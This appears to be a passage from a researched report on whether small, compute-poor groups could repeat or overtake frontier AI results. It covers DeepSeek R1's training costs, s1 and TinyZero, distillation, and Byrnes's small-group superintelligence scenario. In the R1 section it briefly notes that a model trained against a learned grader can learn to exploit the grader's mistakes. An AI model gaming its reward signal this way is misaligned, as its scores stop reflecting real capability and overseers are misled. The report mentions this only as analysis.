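Much of this progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributed most of it to data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effect of replacing GPT-2's design with a recent one to the effect of replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with a far larger and better filtered one from 2025. Changing the data made more difference, but they called it naive to conclude that the work on model design had mattered much less.

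When someone publishes a better collection of text, a small group benefits as much as anyone. But OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data they don't publish, and a small group can benefit from that data only indirectly, for example through distillation.

### Catching an old frontier

If the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold each year, a group with a hundredth of the compute that the leader used for its best model can match that model after t years, where r^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln r.

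According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the leader keeps up that pace and the group's compute stays the same, the leader will have 100 × 5^t times the group's compute when the group catches up with the old model after t years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Estimate | Years to match the old model | Leader's compute advantage by then |
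|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.2 | 85,000-fold |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 | 6,300-fold |
| 16 | Scher, median | 1.7 | 1,400-fold |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 | 610-fold |

With a hundredth of the leader's present compute and r = 3, the group can now match the leader's best model of 1.7 years ago. Since then, the leader's compute has grown about 15-fold and methods have become 6.5 times as efficient, which multiply to a factor of about 100. If the group's compute doesn't grow, the group will be 2.3 years behind a year from now. At r = 60, it starts only 0.8 years behind, but the gap still grows to 1.1 years over the same period.

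Cheaper chips help a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. With a fixed budget and r = 3, this cuts the wait for the old model from 4.2 years to 3.4. But the group would need to increase its compute fivefold a year, as the leader does, to stop falling further behind.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) cites Amodei's point that companies typically spend more on training rather than less when methods improve, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. If a leading company did stop at some level of capability, for safety or because it had reached a ceiling, the table's third column would show how long it took the group to reach that level.

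### Gains that grow with scale

This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains since the networks that came before the transformer predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Including other studies' estimates for better data and two further advances brought the total to about 76-fold, whereas the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 implies about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

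Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gains appear only in larger runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that processes text one word at a time, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens.

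They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the trend among notable models in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and data reduces it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch and the correction account for 88 per cent of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined factor could be only about 20.

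A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, and a 20-fold gain over the same period is about 1.3-fold a year. At the slower rate, the group with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 17 years to match the old model, compared with 4.2 years in the table.

But few groups today are that small. An H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds. The larger run, of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would take about 9,000 chip-hours, or $27,000 at $3 an hour. A small group can therefore already get nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Scale will hold it back only if newer methods need runs far beyond its budget, and the study doesn't test this because it covers nothing after 2023.

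Its figures for large runs are also uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the factor of 352 comes from extending a curve across five orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well and very little time on large LSTMs, which might do better with as much work. Developers with growing budgets also had reason to look for methods that work at scale, so they may have overlooked some that mainly help small models.

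There is also evidence of faster progress at modest model sizes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, though some of that may come from faster chips.

The measured rate of progress can depend on which older method we compare against. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains larger and larger models of this kind, their efficiency compared with an LSTM appears to grow by 63 per cent a year. Their efficiency compared with an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all, because the developer has only bought more chips. A high rate in the past therefore doesn't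 guarantee that next year's methods will save anyone compute.

### What a small experiment can show

Scale also affects who can recognise a good idea. Josephson calls an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and continues to help larger ones. A compute-dependent advance does little for small models, or even harms them, and helps only with a lot of compute.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances, including a faster way to calculate attention, together had the same effect as 3.5 times the compute. The team used earlier studies to estimate the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and classed it as compute-dependent. Josephson guessed that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain so far.

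A small group can find, check and use a compute-independent method without help. A 3.5-fold gain would let a group with 1% of the leader's compute perform as if it had 3.5%, until the leader had the method too.

The group might discard a compute-dependent method after a disappointing test. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, dates from 2019. Researchers then tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and it became important only as models grew. The group might also make the opposite mistake and pursue a method that works only at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

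Even if the group recognised a compute-dependent method, it would gain less from it than a leader would. Suppose the method multiplies effective compute by 3 in the group's runs and by 30 in the leader's. If the leader started with 100 times the group's compute, it would have 1,000 times the group's effective compute once both used the method.

However, a method that needs a lot of compute to exploit may need little to discover. Google's team developed the transformer on eight chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, a modern transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny runs, although later refinements account for part of that lead. By Josephson's own definition, an advance whose benefit appears at a small scale and then grows is compute-independent, so the 99 per cent figure depends on a doubtful classification. A small group could probably have found the transformer and seen that it was better,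 without knowing how much better it would become.

Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world now has fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At $3 an hour each, a hundred H100s cost about $50,000 a week. A group with $2 million could afford 40 week-long experiments of that size, which might be enough to test one good idea but not to search through hundreds.

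The Chinese company DeepSeek found effective methods with limited hardware. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta used 30.8 million on more powerful H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But even DeepSeek's run would have cost over $8 million at $3 per chip-hour, and Josephson judged that the company's most important methods work best at scale.

Josephson's team ran its tests at only one size and left out post-training, where researchers often run many experiments on smaller models. We can therefore infer little from these results about a group that starts from open weights and looks for better ways to train them further.

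If progress depends on larger and larger training runs, AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips will also achieve less. A small group that has built a capable AI researcher but can't buy more compute is in roughly this position. Cunningham and colleagues calculated what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no more people or training compute. A one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, and found evidence that it has recently been rising.

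An Epoch AI newsletter suggests two ways around the shortage of compute. Researchers might find a method that saves a lot of compute at the scale they already have, or very many small improvements that work at any scale. Both are probably hard, according to the newsletter, because otherwise people would have found them already, but neither can be ruled out. Better data might be a third way, since a group may be able to build better training tasks without a larger training run.

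## 2025–2026: How quickly others repeat a frontier result

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, but didn't publish the method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and explained how it had trained the model. Within two weeks, university researchers were getting the same kind of reasoning from much smaller models, for $30 or less.

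How much of the work each group did itself determines whether its fast repeat of a frontier result is evidence that a few academics could produce the next one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, that started from V3-Base, a language model DeepSeek had already pretrained. The team gave this model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer could earn one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The team did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because in long training runs a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

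The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is an answer's reward, and A determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. GRPO saves memory and computation by not using this second network.

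If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only if the pretrained model already succeeds sometimes. Before this training, the model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. A model with a 15.6 per cent chance of solving a given problem has a 93 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance on each attempt were 0.1 per cent, that would fall to 1.6 per cent, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* concluded that most of the difficulty was having a good, cheap base model.

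After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero averaged 77.9 per cent on the AIME problems. Its answers had become much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. They then trained V3-Base on the whole set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for a December 2024 version of o1. It did worse than o1 on graduate-level science (71.5 against 75.7) and much worse on short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0). By Epoch AI's count, o1 was ahead on 6 of the 11 tests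 for which DeepSeek listed both scores.

### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, in a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*. The figure was $294,000, which is the rent for 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the training examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. Headlines such as Business Today's *DeepSeek says it trained AI for just US$294,000 shaking up global tech* (2025) made this sound like the cost of the whole model.

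The cost of the reasoning stage does not include pretraining V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at $5.576 million, at the same hourly rate. Together the two cost about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning stage is only 5 per cent.

Even the larger sum leaves out salaries, earlier research and experiments that didn't work. Before the team applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base, they tried it on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older chips that the $294,000 doesn't cover. Such trials are hard to avoid. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, explains that the theory of reinforcement learning for language models is still undeveloped, so the developers had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model.

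DeepSeek could run a lot of experiments. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of. They put the servers' cost at about $1.6 billion and the staff at around 150. DeepSeek has not confirmed these numbers, but High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of that size. If the chip estimate is right, a tenth of the chips could have repeated all the training of V3 and R1 in under a month.

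R1's run took 512 chips less than twelve days, so Patel and colleagues also seem to have been wrong to suspect that DeepSeek left the compute figure out of the original paper to avoid revealing how many chips it had. But a small final run is no evidence that the company is small. Although DeepSeek was outside the American industry, it had more chips than any university, which makes it a poor example of a small unaffiliated group.

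DeepSeek may also have had unintended help from OpenAI. It acknowledges that the web pages it used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add these answers deliberately, and that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outsiders can't measure how much those pages helped.

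### A thousand examples and a number game

The cheapest reproductions came from universities. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's behaviour. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning for each. They removed the questions that two ordinary models could answer and chose 1,000 of the rest from 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Then they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate these examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 per chip-hour.

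They also made the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop and answer, their program blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". The model often then found its own mistake. The method raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, though the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions.

Qwen had scored 26.7 per cent before these changes, and o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, had scored 44.6. AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement over Qwen was nine more correct answers. On graduate-level science, s1 reached 59.6 per cent, far below o1-preview's 73.3. The full o1 was well ahead on both tests.

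The researchers judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 Gemini solutions correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them. More probably, it learned to use its existing knowledge in longer and more careful attempts. If so, most of the ability came from Qwen's pretraining. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version, about 350,000 times as much as s1's own training. Renting chips for that pretraining would have cost about $7 million.

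*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 team soon replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's in an improved version called s1.1. The project then no longer needed a closed model for its worked solutions, but it still needed another group's reasoning model to learn from.

TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the R1-Zero experiment on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check the result, so the model needs no worked solutions. The team started from an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, used two graphics chips and spent less than $30. The model learned to try different combinations, check them and correct itself, but a version with half a billion parameters did not.

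| Project | Pretrained model | Worked solutions from another developer | Cost of the reasoning stage | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek's own | none added deliberately | $294,000 | 15.6% → 79.8% |
| s1 | Alibaba's, 32 billion parameters | 1,000, from Google | about $21 | 26.7% → 56.7% |
| TinyZero | Alibaba's, 3 billion parameters | none | under $30 | Countdown and multiplication only |

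TinyZero borrowed less than the other university project, but it also achieved less. Its model plays Countdown well but isn't a general reasoner. Still, the project shows that two graphics chips are enough to see the main effect if someone has published a good enough pretrained model.

### How far behind the followers are

DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI announced o1, but only about a month after the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. OpenAI had probably finished the first version of o1 some time before announcing it. Comparing public release dates therefore understates how far behind followers are, since it leaves out the time a leader has a model to itself.

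Patel and colleagues argued that reasoning was unusually easy to copy. The method was new, so a little compute still brought large gains, whereas pretraining had already become expensive. They expected the gap to widen as developers spent more on the new method.

So far there is little sign of that. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months on tests of hacking skill. These leads are short for safety work. Bostrom's imaginary safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, so a four-month lead would end before it was finished.

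The companies that keep this gap small have a lot of compute, though less than the leaders. Many are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. But these two still spent more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy finished recipes.

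A small group can build on large companies' models only as long as those companies publish them. Alibaba, whose models both university projects used, has begun to keep its best models closed, and Meta has wavered between open and closed releases. Open-weight models could therefore quickly fall further behind if a few companies stopped releasing their best models, even if no one became worse at building AI.

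### How a result gets out

Epoch AI describes several ways knowledge leaves a frontier developer. Researchers change jobs or talk informally about their work, and outsiders piece methods together from published hints. For example, academics knew only the outline of the design of DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold 2, when they built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, and it scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90.

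Just knowing that a result is possible also helps others repeat it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because many runners broke four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Suppose a developer has fifty ideas, one of which works, and testing each costs $300,000. Testing them in random order until one works costs $7.7 million on average. If a rival's announcement narrows the list to three, the average falls to $600,000, even if the developer is no cleverer than the rival, because the rival has already paid for most of the failures.

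Most people who tried to copy o1 needed more than OpenAI's announcement. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, many groups tried complicated methods, such as searching through trees of reasoning steps or having several AI agents work together. R1's simple recipe worked better, and once DeepSeek published it, other groups no longer had to guess the method. Large companies with experienced staff may have needed less information. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced o1's method about two weeks after the announcement.

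Followers can also use distillation, as s1 did. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so on a larger scale, by training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. The smallest of these retained the least. When trained on R1's answers, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 per cent.

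Epoch AI's rough guess is that a company using distillation needs several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Leading companies can make distillation harder by withholding their best models or by hiding the reasoning behind their models' answers.

A small unaffiliated group can read papers and learn from published models as easily as anyone, but it can rarely hire people away from OpenAI, where a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year. Frontier developers use most of the same routes to learn from outsiders. They read academic papers, hire academics and study open models. Patel and colleagues expected American companies to almost immediately copy any improvement that DeepSeek published.

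### From copying to coming first

R1, s1 and TinyZero all came after o1, and their makers already knew that long reasoning worked. The s1 model could not have come first, because it was trained to imitate a model that could already reason. Its low cost is good evidence about how far a capability can spread, but almost no evidence about who will discover the next one.

TinyZero is better evidence that a small group might have discovered the idea. A few people could have run such an experiment before o1 if they had thought of it. Reinforcement learning was an old technique, number games are free, and open-weight models already existed, though Alibaba did not release the family that TinyZero used until a week after OpenAI announced o1. But the published attempts after o1 suggest that the idea wasn't obvious, and someone who saw it work on Countdown could not have known how well it would work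 on a model two hundred times as large.

Open weights also strengthen the argument for small groups by reducing how much improvement a group would need from a new idea. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become six times as efficient, the leaders' effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year, or threefold in four months. A group that starts from the best open-weight model, four months behind the best released model, therefore has a gap of about threefold in effective compute to close, rather than the hundredfold or more that separates their budgets. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning methods gave a gain of about tenfold. If a small group had found those methods first, kept them secret and spent $300,000 applying them to the best open model, it might for a while have had the strongest system in the world for mathematics and programming.

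Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a breakthrough of this kind could let a developer with little compute overtake the leaders, but notes that the company that invented reasoning models had plenty of compute. A small group would also have to get the method right within its budget, without a rival's success as a guide. Its advantage would last only until a leader found the same method or heard about it.

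A single tenfold gain would not be an intelligence explosion. To start one, the group's system would have to find one improvement after another before the leaders caught up, using whatever chips the group could rent. No one had to do this to copy o1. A small group could sustain these improvements only if the new method kept working with very little compute.

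## 2025–2026: Whether a new method could need little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects somebody to find a method that needs very little compute. He thinks a small group will probably build superintelligence on a few chips, with almost no warning. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revives this "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2011. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect today's language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

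### The argument from the brain

People all have roughly the same brain design, and they used it to invent farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. The design has to fit into the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Byrnes attributes human intelligence mostly to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. If he is right, there is a relatively simple method for general intelligence that nobody has yet programmed.

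He also thinks language models use the wrong method. They get most of their ability from imitating human writing, so they become useful quickly but have trouble going beyond what people already know. His test is whether an AI can found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He says he believes language models will never pass, whatever developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. Someone who agrees with him about the brain could still expect the large companies to get there first with language models.

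Byrnes guesses that with the new method, a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and could even train it from scratch, though training might take many months. In practice, he expects researchers to use roughly ten H100s and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

It would also need few people. Byrnes thinks that once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, or at most three years for a team of ten. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. His analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Once such a program plays as well as a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, making it far better than the best humans takes little more.

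Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think the sudden rise depends on recursive self-improvement. He thinks human researchers could make the decisive advance themselves, and that AI that improves AI would only shorten the final stage.

### A lifetime of computation

The brain's computation gives a rough idea of how much compute a new method might need. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. At that rate, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds), roughly three times the training compute of GPT-3.

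Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation from what neurons and their connections do, and got a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He thought it less than 10 per cent likely that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP a second. The table assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Brain's rate (FLOP a second) | Thirty years (FLOP) | Cost | Time on ten H100s |
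|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | $21,000 | 4 weeks |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | $2.1 million | 8 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | $210 million | 790 years |

Ten H100s do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in two weeks. Byrnes's forecast therefore holds only if the brain's computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or an AI needs far less computation to learn than a person does. But a well-funded small group could afford the computation implied by the middle estimate if it rented more chips for a shorter time.

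FLOP may also be the wrong measure. In a comment on the essay, one reader argued that brain-like programs depend more on moving data than on arithmetic. The reader cited a chatbot's estimate that matching one brain would take 5,000 graphics chips, but had not checked it.

The calculation also leaves out the work evolution did. A newborn already has the learning rules, drives and basic wiring that make thirty years of experience useful. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report that forecast AI from biological comparisons, put the computation in all animal brains over evolution at about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 human lifetimes. Nobody could get enough compute to repeat that search by brute force. Byrnes thinks nobody has to, because what evolution found is compact and researchers can study existing brains. One commenter put the part of the genome that codes for the brain at about a megabyte, but added that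 a short code can still take a long time to decipher.

The $2.1 million in the table would therefore pay for one training run with a method that already works. A group that first needed a hundred failed full-length runs would spend $210 million on them. The search is cheap only if a good method looks promising in very small tests.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would probably have found such a powerful method by now, because companies spend billions of dollars on AI. He associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI will progress gradually. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where so much money is at stake, which fits what AI Impacts found about past technologies. But some ideas still take a long time to find, as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin did. Few people were trying hard to improve suitcases,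 so the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a better comparison. Nobody has proved it yet despite a $1 million prize, and the proof may look simple once somebody finds it.

Some commenters doubted that the cortex uses a method that is still undiscovered. One cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI and has written that machine learning researchers have already worked out much of what the cortex does. The same commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but no better, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that all these designs might share a weakness that brains don't have.

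A third commenter, who had modeled the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain), thought that the cortex does roughly what a language model does and that the missing ingredient lies elsewhere. If so, developers could add it to existing language models, and the companies with the best models would benefit most.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

Another of Christiano's arguments is a bigger problem for the idea that a small group could win. He argues that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. Developers could use more chips, higher speeds and many copies to make up for an early version's faults, so the technology would become useful long before it became efficient. If he is right, the economy should speed up visibly before anyone builds superintelligence.

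Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the point in the comments. He expected someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. If the first useful version needed a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, or 10^27 FLOP by the middle estimate, it would cost about $2 billion, which only a frontier developer could pay. A group with $2 million could match that version after three years if methods then became ten times as efficient each year, or after more than six years if they became three times as efficient each year.

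Byrnes replies that he can't see what would hold the method back for that long. Once researchers understand in outline how the brain works, they can look up the details in about 100,000 existing papers. He expects most of the difficulty to come earlier, while language models are still better at everything the method can do.

Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps and keeps only those that help, so if the brain contains, say, twenty innovations, each should be useful before the rest are in place. A reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. If researchers find the method by reinventing intelligence step by step, they should get useful weaker versions first, but if they find it by reconstructing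 the brain, they might not.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about how quickly AI would pass through the range of human ability. In one training run, a system related to AlphaZero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. Greenblatt thought this example made progress look too easy, and estimated that a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute as a skilled one. If the skilled version cost $10,000, the superhuman one would cost at most $3 million, which a small group might raise, but a $2 million skilled version would put the cost at $60 million to $600 million.

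### Large companies and language models

A large company could also adopt a small group's idea and develop it faster. With 100,000 chips, it could run 10,000 ten-chip experiments at once. Byrnes thinks this advantage would matter little, because so little work would remain. The method might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, perhaps in a single training run. The group would not need a product or much investment, so outsiders might not notice it in time. But Byrnes also says the researchers moving towards this method publish their papers and code. Companies can read those too, so a small group would have to find the last steps itself and keep them secret.

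Language models might reach superintelligence first, or discover the better method themselves. Byrnes rejects the first possibility, and he expects language models to help researchers find the method only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. In November 2026, METR found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, which counts against that comparison. If AI agents do much of the searching, the developers that can run the most agents have the best chance of finding the new method.

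One commenter found Byrnes's view somewhat reassuring. The commenter argued that if language models stall, there is little reason to expect a replacement within ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Greenblatt replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. Even so, he put the chance of human-level general AI within a decade at only about 20 per cent if current progress stalls.

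Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario itself at about 3 per cent. In his version, a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This is narrower than Byrnes's claim, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against the scenario, but only by about two to one, which would lower a starting estimate of 50 per cent to 33.

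### Tiny networks and coloured grids

Since 2025, several very small networks have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few example pairs in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into another. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original ARC-AGI-1.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, less than half as many as AlexNet. Its design, inspired by the brain, combines a module that updates quickly with one that updates slowly. HRM works on a puzzle internally in many rounds, without writing out its reasoning. The start-up Sapient Intelligence, which built it, reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks.

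ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested HRM on tasks it had never published. HRM solved 32 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) describes how ARC Prize also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two-speed design. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its answer.

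HRM had also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles in the test, though not on the answers. The testers found that practising on other puzzles helped it only a little. It has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can try an answer, whereas a person can just look at them. A small group could afford the compute for this kind of learning, but it is nearly the opposite of the general ability that Byrnes has in mind.

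*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), developed at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, more than DeepSeek's R1 and several other large models of the time. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the ARC-AGI-1 score to a different technique, in which the model solves many altered copies of each puzzle and takes a majority vote.

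CompressARC, another small system, uses no outside data. It trains a new network on each puzzle alone and solves about 20 to 34 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to ARC Prize. Some of them can therefore be solved by methods that need very little data or compute. But the puzzles have small grids, exact answers and rules that require almost no knowledge of the world, and few problems in AI research are like that.

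### From puzzles to language

In August 2026 the company Pathway reported a small model that avoids one of HRM's weaknesses by answering a puzzle from its examples without further training. The model, described by Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) in *BDH-CQ*, has 150 million parameters. It solved 29.5 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 each. By their figures, a small OpenAI model with a slightly higher score cost 11 times as much after a price cut. But they compared their own hardware costs with the price OpenAI charges customers, and elsewhere in the paper they list a cost of $0.0027 for the same score.

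Co-authors of the paper carried out the audit that Engdahl and colleagues call independent, and they reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters. In the tests, after seeing examples with two to four bars, the model could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but it got only 8 of 24 answers right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Engdahl and colleagues left language and mathematics for later work.

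Sapient has tried its design on language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model in 46 hours on 16 H100s, for about $1,472. The run took about 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the middle estimate for a human lifetime. The model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of school mathematics and 60.7 per cent on a broad exam of general knowledge. A two-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with about 430 times as much compute, scored 53.0 and 64.5 per cent on the same tests.

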